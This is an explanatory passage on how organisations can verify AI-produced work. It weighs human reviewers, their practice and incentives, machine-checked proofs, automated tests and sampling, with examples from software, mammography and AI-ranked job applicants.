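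A person who reads an AI reviewer's verdict before checking the work may defer to it, which removes the only check independent of the models' training. An office that uses an AI reviewer should therefore test it on errors that AI systems made in real work, because errors planted by people may be much easier for it to find.

### Practice, machine proofs or narrower use

Organisations can respond by keeping people practised. A software company could, for example, have programmers steer or contribute to most of the changes its AI makes. They would probably get far more practice than the Finnish accountants did. But directing an agent is different from finding a fault in finished code, so the company would still have to test how well they find faults.

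Mitchell and colleagues suggest changes to the job itself. The person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from approving it, and a company should not judge overseers by how much they review. It could also watch for reviews that take no longer as the work becomes more complicated. These measurements amount to workplace surveillance, as they concede, and staff could easily learn to leave a page open for longer. Still, the proposals deal with a cause that training cannot fix. The firm that reviewed the Florida bridge, for example, lacked the budget to examine its joints.

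Another response is to have a machine check the work by fixed rules. Proof checkers like those mathematicians use can also confirm that software has a particular property, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

Such a checker is a far more independent check than a second language model, because it has not learned from the same text as the AI that wrote the software. But it verifies only what the proof states. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error does not show that the program gives the right answers.

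Someone still has to choose the right properties to prove. If a programmer asks only for proof that a sorting program always returns a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The programmer also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input.

Organisations can also limit AI to work whose results they can test. If an AI plans a day's deliveries, a short program can confirm that every parcel has a van and add up the distance, without anyone having to understand how the AI found the route. The quality of the test matters a great deal, because code can pass all its tests and still be wrong, and an automated test of a written report may miss faults that an expert would notice. Hand grading is a better test for such work, but it takes experts' time, so an organisation can usually do it only for a sample.

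A machine-checked proof offers the strongest protection against errors when people can state exactly what they need. Testing suits a wider range of work, including mammography, where later diagnoses show how often the software was wrong, though too late for some patients. Keeping experts in practice at checking by hand is the least reliable of the three methods, but it is the only one that can catch an error nobody thought to define or test for.

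The AI Act covers AI systems that rank job applicants. A recruiter who oversees such a system can make little use of proofs or tests, because nobody can write a formal definition of a good employee and the company never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. The recruiter could assess a sample of applications before seeing the AI's ranking. This would keep the recruiter in practice and reveal disagreements with the AI, but it wouldn't show which assessment is right.
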